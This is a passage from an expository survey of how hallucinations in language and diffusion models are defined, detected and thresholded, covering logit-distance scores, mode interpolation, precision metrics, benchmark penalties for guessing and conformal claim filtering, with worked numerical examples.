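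Both sides are partly right. Suppose we place 360 points around a circle, one at each degree. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbours, is outside the hull because the straight line between the neighbours cuts inside the circle. This remains true however many points we add. But the new point is outside by only 0.004% of the radius, and along the circle it lies between its neighbours. Balestriero and colleagues are right about where the hull is, but it is the wrong boundary for deciding what is unfamiliar.

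*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends using the hull to define the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us which outputs to reject. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a third category, hyperpolation, for points outside even the smallest flat space that contains the data. If we draw our circle on a sheet of paper, a point on the sheet outside the circle is extrapolation and a point above the sheet is hyperpolation. This category could identify data that vary in an entirely new direction. However, the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR probably span all 3,072 dimensions, in which case no new photograph would count as hyperpolation.

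*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) warned that the hull test becomes useless when there are more dimensions than samples. A test based on the nearest training points would accept the new point on the circle, but someone would have to choose the distance cutoff.

### Two distances inside a language model

Researchers have long used feature-based methods to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. A language model is also a kind of classifier, with one class for each token. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of these methods to detect wrong answers.

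As before, the logit of a token c is w_c · h, where h is the network's vector for the text so far and w_c is the token's row in W. (Some models add a constant for each token, but the main one in this study doesn't.) Let a be the token with the highest logit, and let m be the average of h over the training data. One score measures how far the weight vector of a extends in the direction of h − m:

proximity = w_a · (h − m) / ‖h − m‖

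The bars denote the length of a vector. The other score depends on how far h would have to move before another token, c, had as high a logit as a:

distance to c = (logit of a − logit of c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖

The points where two tokens are equally likely form the decision boundary between them. The boundary score averages the distance from h to the boundaries between a and its k most likely alternatives, then divides by ‖h − m‖. To judge a whole answer, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues average either score over all its tokens and treat a low average as a sign of hallucination.

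Suppose h has only two numbers, m is (0, 0), and the weight vectors are (2, 1) for "2009" and (1, 1) for "2008". Here are the scores for two values of h, with k = 1:

| | h = (2, 1) | h = (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "2009" | 5 | 2 |
| Logit of "2008" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Proximity | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| Distance to the boundary with "2008" | 2 | 0.5 |
| Boundary score | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The model would choose "2009" in both cases, but it is closer to choosing "2008" in the second, and both scores are lower there.

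### Results on reasoning questions

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on common-sense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA). The usual baseline is perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p̂ per token, which ranks answers in the same order as their average log-probability. These are the AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones:

| Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
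|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| Highest token probability | 66.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Proximity | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Boundary score with the best k | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% |

The boundary score performs best in every column, though on CSQA it still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about 31% of pairs. The choice of k matters little. On CSQA the best k was 1,000, but using only the runner-up still gave 68.6%.

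Both scores also did better than semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Semantic entropy is close to the remedy we reached for birthdays, but it scored only 60.6% on CSQA. It had just three samples per question, and correct chains of reasoning can differ widely, which makes them hard to group.

The results mostly carried over to other models. On Qwen-3-32B, which is about ten times as large, the boundary score reached 80.6% on GSM8K, while proximity fell slightly behind perplexity (75.8% against 76.9%). Liu, Pourreza and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

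The study shows that these distances help to predict errors, but not that the errors are out of distribution, because Liu, Pourreza and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that isn't factually correct. On the multiple-choice tests, an answer counts as correct if its final letter matches the key, even if the reasoning before it is bizarre.

They replaced the average m over Llama's training data, which would be impractical to measure, with the point where the logits vary least across tokens. Llama-3.2-3B adds no constants to its logits, so that point is the origin, where every logit is zero. The proximity score then reduces to the highest logit divided by the length of h. This score depends on weights the model learned in training, but it doesn't measure distance from any training example.

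They also tried an average measured from CSQA's own training questions. Its AUROC was 62.8%, slightly below perplexity's. Only the version that used no data worked. This doesn't prove that the true average would do badly, because a few thousand quiz questions are a poor sample of a language model's training data.

### Whether such detectors ask the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither features nor uncertainty can reliably show that an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measured how far each image's features were from those of the training classes, had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave both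 nearly the same features.

To find out how much better a detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. Even with this advantage, they estimated that indistinguishable features caused an error of over 5% on a difficult test with the largest network. Using only the most useful features raised a standard detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

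Methods based on uncertainty have a different weakness. A classifier may be uncertain how to label an ordinary photograph because it contains both a desk and a lamp. It can also be confident about a kind of image that wasn't in its training data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, these methods also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

An obvious fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.

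Like Le Lan and Dinh, they object to using a generative model's likelihood without comparing it with the likelihood under another distribution. A better model of the training data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the familiar data as the score gives an AUROC of about 86%. Using the density from a false model centred far to the left of both gives 92%, because it assigns lower density to larger values, which are more likely to be unfamiliar in this example.

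Liu, Pourreza and colleagues published their study a year later and don't discuss this argument. They could reply that they want to find wrong answers, and that checking whether the model is unsure which token to choose is a sensible way to do so. I think this reply defends their detector but not their description of it, because a score can predict errors by measuring uncertainty without measuring distance from the training data.

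Li and colleagues studied classifiers and their inputs, so their figures don't carry over directly to text that a language model generates. Training a model to predict all kinds of text favors learning far more distinctions than training a network only to separate cats from trucks. But a language model can still be close to a boundary because of ordinary uncertainty. After the word "The", for example, it may be close to the boundaries between hundreds of tokens even though nothing is wrong.

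A low boundary score would rightly flag the invented birthday, since the model has no basis for choosing one date over another. It would also flag the correct date if the model had guessed it. A misconception that the model has learned well should score high and go unflagged. Still, on TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit misconceptions, the proximity score had an AUROC of 68.2%, so the small Llama model must have been less certain of many of its false answers than of its true ones.

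## Image hallucination defined as leaving the support of the data

Some researchers who study images define a hallucination as an image that the real data would never contain. This definition suits models that generate images without a prompt, because there is no reference for a factual check. Researchers who build detectors for text usually start with wrong answers instead and look for a distance that predicts them.

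Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, call a generated sample x a hallucination if

p(x) < ε

Here p is the density of the real data, and ε is zero or very close to zero. An image that is likely under the model's own distribution, p̂, can still be a hallucination, because the definition depends only on p.

Their simplest example uses single numbers in place of images. The data form three clusters, each a bell curve with a third of the probability, centred on 1, 2 and 3:

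p(x) = [exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x − 2)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x − 3)²/2σ²)] / (3σ√(2π))

The standard deviation, σ, is 0.05. At the centre of a cluster, one exponential is 1 and the others are negligible, so the density is about 2.7. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the two nearest centres, so two of the exponentials are exp(−50). The density there is about 10⁻²¹, so a model that outputs 1.5 has hallucinated.

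If the clusters are widened to σ = 0.25 with the same centres, the value 1.5 is only two standard deviations from the neighbouring centres. Its density is about 0.14, roughly a quarter of the peak density, so it is an ordinary output.

A bell curve never reaches zero, so nothing in this example would be a hallucination if ε were 0. Aithal and colleagues instead count an output as a hallucination if it is more than about six standard deviations from a centre, where the density is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The advantage of using ε = 0 would be that a density of zero stays zero under any smooth change of coordinates, while nonzero densities can change.

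### How a diffusion model fills the gaps

To teach a diffusion model to remove noise, a program mixes each real image x₀ with random noise n:

noisy image = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × n

The number a falls from 1 to nearly 0, typically over 1,000 steps, so the last version is almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict n from the noisy image and the step number. To make a new image, a program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. At any step, we can also put the predicted noise into the formula and solve for x₀, the model's current prediction of the finished image.

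Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, which is the slope of the log-density. The score points towards nearby values that are more common in the data, and each step moves the unfinished image in that direction.

Near the end of the process, hardly any noise is left, so the score is close to that of the data. For the three narrow clusters, the score is about −189 at 1.49, a strong push down towards 1, and about +189 at 1.51, an equal push up towards 2. For the wide clusters, it changes only from −0.5 to +0.5 over the same interval.

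Neural networks reproduce such an abrupt jump poorly. Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score beside the true one and found a gentler slope in place of the jump. A value that lands near 1.5 is therefore pushed too weakly and may still be in the gap when the process ends. They call this mode interpolation, because statisticians call such clusters modes.

They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from the three clusters and drew 100 million samples. Some samples fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. Fewer did when the model had more training data or more steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. With 25 clusters in a square grid, samples fell only in the gaps between nearest neighbours.

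The best evidence for their explanation is that when they generated samples with the true score instead of the network's estimate, none fell between the clusters.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation from the other direction. They deliberately made the learned score smoother by penalising large weights in the network, and more samples fell in the gaps. They also proved a lower limit on the model's density at a point x outside the data:

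p̂(x) ≥ C × exp(−Sd − Ld²/2)

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest region of high density, C is the lowest model density on the edge of that region, S is an upper bound on the size of the learned score, and L is an upper bound on how fast the score changes. With d = 0.2, S = 120 and L = 400, the exponential is e⁻³². A smoother network that halves both S and L raises the exponential to e⁻¹⁶, which is nearly nine million times as large.

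The inequality also shows that p̂ is positive everywhere, just as softmax gives every string some probability. But it sets only a lower limit on the density. A steeper score lowers that limit but not necessarily the density itself, so the case for steeper scores depends on experiments. Bhosale and colleagues added a training penalty for scores that are too smooth. On pictures of playing cards, where a hallucination might be a seven with eight symbols, the penalty reduced one model's error rate from 22.4% to 2.3%.

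### Two squares and six fingers

Aithal and colleagues next made images with three columns. Separate coin flips decided whether the first column contained a triangle, the second a square, and the third a pentagon, so no image could contain the same shape twice. They trained a model on 5,000 of these images, and about 5% of its outputs had two shapes of the same kind.

Those outputs are outside the support of p by construction, but they aren't simple interpolations. Averaging an image with a square near the top and one with a square near the bottom gives two grey squares, whereas the model drew two complete ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore plotted the network's internal representations, and found that images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This evidence is weaker than the check with the true score, because t-SNE, the plotting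 method they used, can distort distances between groups.

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, from a collection in which 190 people opened and closed their fingers against a white background. Some generated hands had too few fingers, and others had six to eight. They compare the extra fingers to the second square. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so they couldn't repeat the check that worked well for the clusters. They hypothesize that mode interpolation causes the extra fingers in large image generators.

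### Predictions that don't settle

If hallucinations come from regions where the score changes abruptly, the model's prediction of the finished image should keep changing there. Aithal and colleagues found this in the three-cluster example. For valid samples, the prediction settled in about the last 20 steps, but for samples that ended in a gap, it continued to move. Their detector measures the variance of the prediction over a chosen range of steps:

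average of (prediction at step t − average prediction)²

A sample with a high variance counts as a hallucination. These were the results:

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For the three synthetic datasets, they summarise this as removing over 95% of hallucinations and keeping 96% of valid samples. But hallucinations are much rarer than valid samples in the shapes experiment. If the rate is 5%, about 375 of the 7,500 images would have a repeated shape. The detector would remove about 356 of them, along with 356 valid images, so half of the images it rejects would be valid.

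For hands, they labelled 88 images with five fingers and 40 with some other number. At the reported rates, the detector would keep about 71 good hands and eight bad ones, cutting the share of bad hands from 31% to 10%. That is useful for somebody who can generate as many images as they like. The detector depends on choosing the right steps, which were the last 15 for the three clusters but a much earlier range for the shapes.

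Aithal and colleagues also trained successive models on their predecessors' output, and the share of images with repeated shapes grew rapidly from one generation to the next. This makes the definition ambiguous. An image with two squares has zero density under the original data, but once such images are in the training set, it is inside the support of the next model's training data. Anyone who applies the definition to a model trained partly on generated images has to specify whether p is the distribution of the original data or of the training set.

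### Quality scores that miss wrong counts

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often models draw the wrong number of things. They built three datasets:

- 30,000 images of simple shapes, with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon
- 30,000 computer-rendered images of a table, with at most one mug, one apple and one clock
- 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers

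Every image in the first two sets contains at least one object. The researchers trained a diffusion model on each set and used other networks to count the objects in the generated images. With the standard 1,000-step method, 0.6% of the shape images, 5% of the table images and 10.8% of the hands had a wrong count. The researchers used another network to identify failures such as blur and badly deformed fingers, which they kept separate from wrong counts.

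Faster methods use fewer steps, and one would expect adding steps to help. On hands, a common fast method gave these results:

| Steps | Wrong number of fingers | Other failures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.0% | 18.1% | 29.9 |
| 50 | 13.9% | 12.5% | 26.4 |
| 100 | 14.6% | 10.6% | 25.2 |

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a standard quality score that compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. FID improved as blur and deformities became less common, even though more hands had the wrong number of fingers. For the table images, FID and wrong counts tended to improve together, so their correlation was positive for tables and negative for hands. Other failures on hands had a correlation with FID of over 0.88 in every comparison.

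Fu and colleagues also trained a model to draw each hand together with its silhouette. At 100 steps, this reduced wrong finger counts from 14.6% to 10.5%, but FID worsened from 25.2 to 34.7. A developer choosing between the two models by FID would have picked the one that made more of these mistakes. The silhouettes presumably help because a network can learn the outline of five fingers more easily than a full photograph.

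An overall measure of how closely generated images match the data can thus miss an obvious fault. To find this one, the researchers had to decide beforehand that the number of fingers mattered and build a way to count them.

### Too many ways to vary

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, write that structural hallucinations, such as extra fingers or misaligned eyes, lack a formal definition and that people have to identify them by eye. Tian and colleagues had said much the same of hallucinations in general. Aithal and colleagues had already published a definition, but nobody can calculate p for a photograph of a hand, so even they had to look at the hands and count the fingers.

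Sobieski and colleagues look instead at an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways the image can vary while remaining something the model would produce. A point on a thread has a local dimension of 1 because it can move only along the thread, and a point on a sheet of paper has a local dimension of 2. A generated hand might vary in pose, skin tone and lighting. If the number of fingers can also vary, the image has a dimension it shouldn't have.

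They estimate the dimension by adding a small amount of random noise n to a finished image and having the model predict it:

local dimension ≈ average of ‖n − predicted n‖²

Suppose the model makes only images that lie on a flat sheet within a much larger space. It can detect noise that pushes an image off the sheet, because no valid images lie there, but not noise along the sheet, because the result looks like another valid image. Each direction along the sheet therefore adds about 1 to the squared error, and each direction off the sheet adds about 0.

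On 128 generated hands, this estimate separated good hands from bad ones better than the variance of the model's predictions did, even when the researchers chose the best range of steps for the variance. They then built a method that steers image generation towards lower dimensions. It reduced the share of bad hands from 29.3% to 9.0%, while the better of two versions of Tian and colleagues' method reduced it only to 25.8%. On animal faces, the share of bad images fell from 6.9% to 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

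The method was less successful on Stable Diffusion XL, a large general-purpose image generator. Sobieski and colleagues chose a prompt that often produced bad hands, and the method reduced the share of images with bad hands from 77.1% to 53.1%. No single setting worked for every image. They suggest that a correct hand in front of an elaborate pattern can have as high a dimension as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain wall.

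Local dimension is a property of p̂ because it describes the images that the model can make. If a model had learned from faulty data that all hands have six fingers, the sixth finger would add no dimension. Even the labels in these experiments depend on a reference, because annotators first looked at 128 real images from each dataset to learn how much the images varied. The annotators still often disagreed about which generated images were bad.

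For a grid of clusters, Sobieski and colleagues counted any sample more than three standard deviations from the nearest centre as a hallucination. About 1.1% of samples from the true distribution are that far out, so even a perfect model would have that hallucination rate.

### Estimating the support from examples

When we have examples but no formula for p, we can estimate its support by drawing a region around each example. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, convert real and generated images into the features that an image classifier computes. They surround each real image's features with a sphere that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the real images. The spheres together are the estimated support. They build a second set of spheres around the generated images and calculate

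precision = share of generated images inside the spheres of real images

recall = share of real images inside the spheres of generated images

A model has low precision when it makes many images unlike the data, and low recall when the data contain many images unlike its own. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) interprets this kind of precision as an estimate of the probability that p̂ assigns to the support of p. One minus the precision therefore estimates the hallucination rate as Aithal and colleagues define it.

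Whether a generated sample falls outside the estimated support depends on k. Suppose the real data are 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10, and a model generates 1.02, 1.04, 1.08, 1.50, 2.02 and 2.04. With k = 1, every real point has a neighbour 0.05 away, so the estimated support runs from 0.95 to 1.15 and from 1.95 to 2.15. The value 1.50 is outside it, and precision is five out of six. With k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of 1.00 is 2.00, so the sphere around 1.00 has a radius of 1, which covers the whole gap and raises precision to 100%.

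Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 for sets of 50,000 images, where neighbours are much closer together. An isolated example can still have too large a sphere. If we add a real value of 3.00 to our data, its nearest neighbour is 0.90 away, so even with k = 1 its sphere accepts everything from 2.10 to 3.90. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes several attempts to fix this, including one that computes precision from both sets of spheres and uses the lower figure.

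Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected known failures of such metrics and turned them into simple tests. One test uses two distributions that differ completely in one dimension but are identical in many others. Every metric failed many of the tests, and the paper concludes that all current metrics of this kind are flawed.

Extra fingers also change only one aspect of an image, and a classifier can recognise a hand without counting its fingers. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues preferred features that seemed to emphasise exact spatial arrangement less, because two photographs rarely match in every detail. Such features are sensible for judging general realism, but they may put a six-fingered hand well inside a sphere around an ordinary one.

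Even so, precision is often the best measure available for varied photographs. Bhosale and colleagues used it for ImageNet because no hallucination detector exists at that scale. Their penalty for smooth scores raised one model's precision from 0.56 to 0.68 and its recall from 0.41 to 0.51. Another method had a precision of 0.75 but a recall of only 0.23, so it probably avoided strange images partly by making less varied ones. Discarding unlikely tokens in text involves the same trade-off. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted a face generator's variety as far as possible, it had high precision and zero recall.

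### People with six fingers

Fu and colleagues count a six-fingered hand as a hallucination because every hand in their training data has five fingers. If the data were photographs of everyone in the world, the same image would be inside the support, because some people have six fingers on a hand.

We can't infer that six-fingered hands don't exist just because a dataset has none. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 has such a hand. A random group of 190 people, the number who posed for the photographs that Aithal and colleagues used, would include no such person 83% of the time.

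A blank black image is a normal sample in Aithal and colleagues' data, because all three coin flips come up empty one time in eight. Fu and colleagues used nearly the same shapes but required at least one per image, so they count a blank image as a hallucination.

Choosing the whole world as the reference also means that the definition misses errors in frequency. Suppose one hand in 1,000 has six fingers and a model draws six fingers on one hand in ten. The model is clearly wrong, but each of those images could be a realistic photograph of a person who exists, so none would be outside the support. We can detect the error only by measuring how often six-fingered hands occur across many images.

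Most users who ask for a picture of a hand want an ordinary one, so the reference that matters to them is ordinary hands rather than the training set or the human population. They would count a six-fingered hand as an error, but a medical illustrator who needs a picture of one would not.

### New combinations of familiar things

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a giraffe reading in a submarine, which probably nobody has photographed. If p is the distribution of photographs, the picture has negligible density under p and is a hallucination by definition, even if it is exactly what the user wanted. A new theorem also counts as a hallucination if p describes what mathematicians have written. We could choose a broader p, such as everything an illustrator might draw, but it would also include six-fingered hands.

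Bhosale and colleagues try to separate useful novelty from error by dividing generated images into three groups:

- hallucinated: p(x) ≤ ε
- memorised: p(x) > ε, and x is within a small distance δ of a training image
- generalised: p(x) > ε, and x is farther than δ from every training image

They tested this with pictures of chessboards. About 10⁴⁴ positions are legal, and the dataset contains 190,000 images. A program reads the pieces from each generated picture and checks whether the position is legal. Illegal positions count as hallucinated, exact copies of training positions as memorised, and all other legal positions as generalised. Their penalty reduced the share of illegal positions from 71% to 56% for one model and from 11.7% to 9.3% for another.

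The program checks whether a position is legal in chess, not how probable it is under p. A position with nine white queens can be legal, but people almost never reach one. It would count as generalised under the rules but could count as hallucinated if p were the distribution of positions from real games. If all 10⁴⁴ legal positions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴, and any larger ε would make all of them hallucinations.

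Photographs have no such set of rules, and Bhosale and colleagues say that reliably detecting hallucinations in natural images remains an open problem. We can see why by changing the shapes experiment. Suppose we remove every training image that contains both a triangle and a pentagon, then retrain the model. We might praise it for generalising if it draws a triangle with a pentagon, but we would call it a mistake if it draws two squares. Both images have zero density under the new training data, and we judge them differently only because we have in mind a rule that forbids repeated shapes but allows new combinations.

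The smoothing that produces errors may also make new images possible. If the 5,000 photographs of hands were the entire distribution and the model used its exact score, the process would end at one of those photographs every time. To draw a new hand, a model has to learn a smoother score. Sobieski and colleagues cite earlier work in which an unusually low local dimension indicated a memorised image, whereas in their own experiments a high one indicated a hallucination. Reducing the dimension too far could therefore make the model copy real photographs instead of drawing extra fingers, although in their tests the correct images were as varied as those from other methods.

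## Setting the threshold and proving a bound

A local dimension that is too high can mean an extra finger in a generated image, and one that is too low can mean a copied photograph, but the dimension alone doesn't determine either cutoff. Probability, typicality and distance also only give scores, so somebody has to decide at which value to start rejecting outputs.

### False alarms and misses

Take a detector that gives higher scores to more suspicious answers, and 1,000 answers of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Suppose the scores of the right answers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of the wrong answers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A right answer that the detector flags is a false alarm, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a miss:

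| Flag answers that score above | False alarms (out of 900) | Misses (out of 100) | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 278 | 7 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 143 | 16 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 60 | 31 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 20 | 50 | 71% |

All four rows describe the same detector, which has an AUROC of 92%, so we can't use the AUROC to choose among them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, and only a detector that separates the two groups better can reduce both. For birthdays missing from the training data, no threshold on probability can separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

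### Putting a price on wrong answers

One way to choose a threshold is to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If a model has a chance c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

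This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so answering pays only above a confidence of t. Here is the expected score of a model that is 62% confident of "2009":

| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.52 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.80 |

(The preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above a confidence of two-thirds.)

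If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing a birthday at random scores better on average than abstaining, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A penalty of more than 1/364 of a point per wrong answer would make abstaining the better choice. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed have no such penalty. The tenth uses a rubric that may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing false claims.

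"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the confidence threshold t and the scoring rule in each question. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions. Earlier hallucination tests often had penalties too, but mostly didn't tell the model about them. If t is hidden, a high penalty favors models that abstain often and a low penalty favors models that guess, so the ranking depends on a choice the models couldn't take into account. If t is in the question, the best policy at every value is to answer when the model's confidence c is above t and abstain otherwise. An auditor can check whether a model follows this policy by comparing its right and wrong answers at several values of t. This check uses only the answers, so the auditor doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to phrase a claim.

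Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as tests of software repair, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in each application, which designers of a general benchmark can't know but a deployer often can. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be L/(1 + L). That is 20% for an entertainment chatbot with L = 0.25 and 99% for a medical one with L = 99.

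The derivation holds only if c is the true chance of being right. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. At t = 0.75 it will answer, and lose an average of 0.6 points each time. A model with near-total confidence in the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains will repeat it at almost any t.

### Conformal prediction with ten answers

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from labelled examples, and it doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to decide which claims to delete from an answer. We can follow the steps with ten answers:

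1. Split each answer into claims, give every claim a confidence score, and have people mark the claims that are false or that they can't verify.
2. For each answer, write down the score of its most confident bad claim. Deleting every claim with that score or a lower one would leave only good claims.
3. Sort the ten numbers. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.88.
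4. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and take the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of examples. For α = 0.2, that is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so we take the ninth number, 0.71.
5. In every new answer, delete all claims that score 0.71 or less.

To see why this works, suppose we could also compute the number from step 2 for a new answer. If the new question is of the same kind as the ten old ones, this number is equally likely to take any of the 11 positions when ranked with the ten old numbers. The filter removes every bad claim if the new number is among the lowest nine. This happens with probability 9/11, or about 82%, which meets the 80% we asked for.

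Suppose the new answer is the short biography of Obama from earlier. The model gives a confidence of 0.95 to his birth in Hawaii, 0.90 to his law degree, 0.60 to the inauguration in 2008 and 0.20 to the boiled eggs. The filter keeps the first two claims and deletes the rest. If the model had scored the inauguration claim 0.90, the filter would have kept the false date, and this answer would have been one of the failures that α allows.

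A very low error rate requires more examples. With ten examples and α = 0.05, the threshold would have to be the 11th of ten numbers, so the only safe filter deletes everything. An α of 0.05 requires at least 19 examples.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a random one, but a bad score makes the filter delete many true claims. The best practical score that Mohri and Hashimoto tried comes from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers support each claim. This helps detect invented birthdays because a model that is guessing tends to give a different date each time. In one of their examples, the filter removed the date of birth from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy and kept most of the claims about his career.

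They tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves because they had found many mistakes in paid annotators' labels. The filter raised the share of biographies free of bad claims from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about 10% of the steps.

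The 80% is an average over questions. If 95% of biographies of famous people and 65% of those of obscure people are free of errors, an equal mixture meets the target, but someone who asks only about obscure people will find errors in 35% of the biographies. The 80% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose half of their 50 prompts to set the threshold, the share of correct answers in the other half had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A developer who sets the threshold from one small labelled set could therefore get a share of correct answers well below 80%.

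An answer also counts as correct if the filter removes every claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure how often the filter leaves any claims, and whether those claims are enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had received reference documents containing the information they needed. Larger models weren't consistently better at scoring claims, and a small program that checks whether a document supports a claim did as well as the large models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

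### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All of this assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of what we observe. We don't need to know the distribution they come from, but they must all come from the same one.

Even a change of settings can break the assumption. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied multiple-choice questions, for which conformal prediction returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They ran eight small models at a temperature of 0.5, with their weights compressed to save memory. When they set the threshold under the same conditions, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average. When they set it at another temperature or level of compression,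 without changing the questions or the trained models, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

The three-token vocabulary from the start shows how this can happen. "2008" has a probability of 26.8% at a temperature of 2 and 1.8% at 0.5, so a threshold of 10% keeps it at the higher temperature and drops it at the lower one. If the right answer is often the model's second most likely token, the threshold that worked at a temperature of 2 will exclude many right answers at 0.5. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary instead. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a simple repair in which they compute a threshold for every setting that might occur and use the most permissive one. This restores the guarantee for all those settings but makes the sets larger and so less informative.

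Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in claim filtering. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, and on mathematics problems it fell far below. They also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and correctness dropped sharply as the proportion of replaced claims rose. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled examples brought correctness back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

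So a conformal threshold has its own reference distribution, the cases that somebody chose to label. A filter tuned on biographies carries no guarantee for a question about a new theorem.

### Combining several detectors

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They collect prompts that a model answers well and compute several suspicion scores for each. A new prompt counts as likely to produce hallucinations if its scores would be unusual for that group. For each score, they calculate a conformal p-value:

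(1 + number of good prompts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of good prompts)

If 19 of 999 good prompts score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%.

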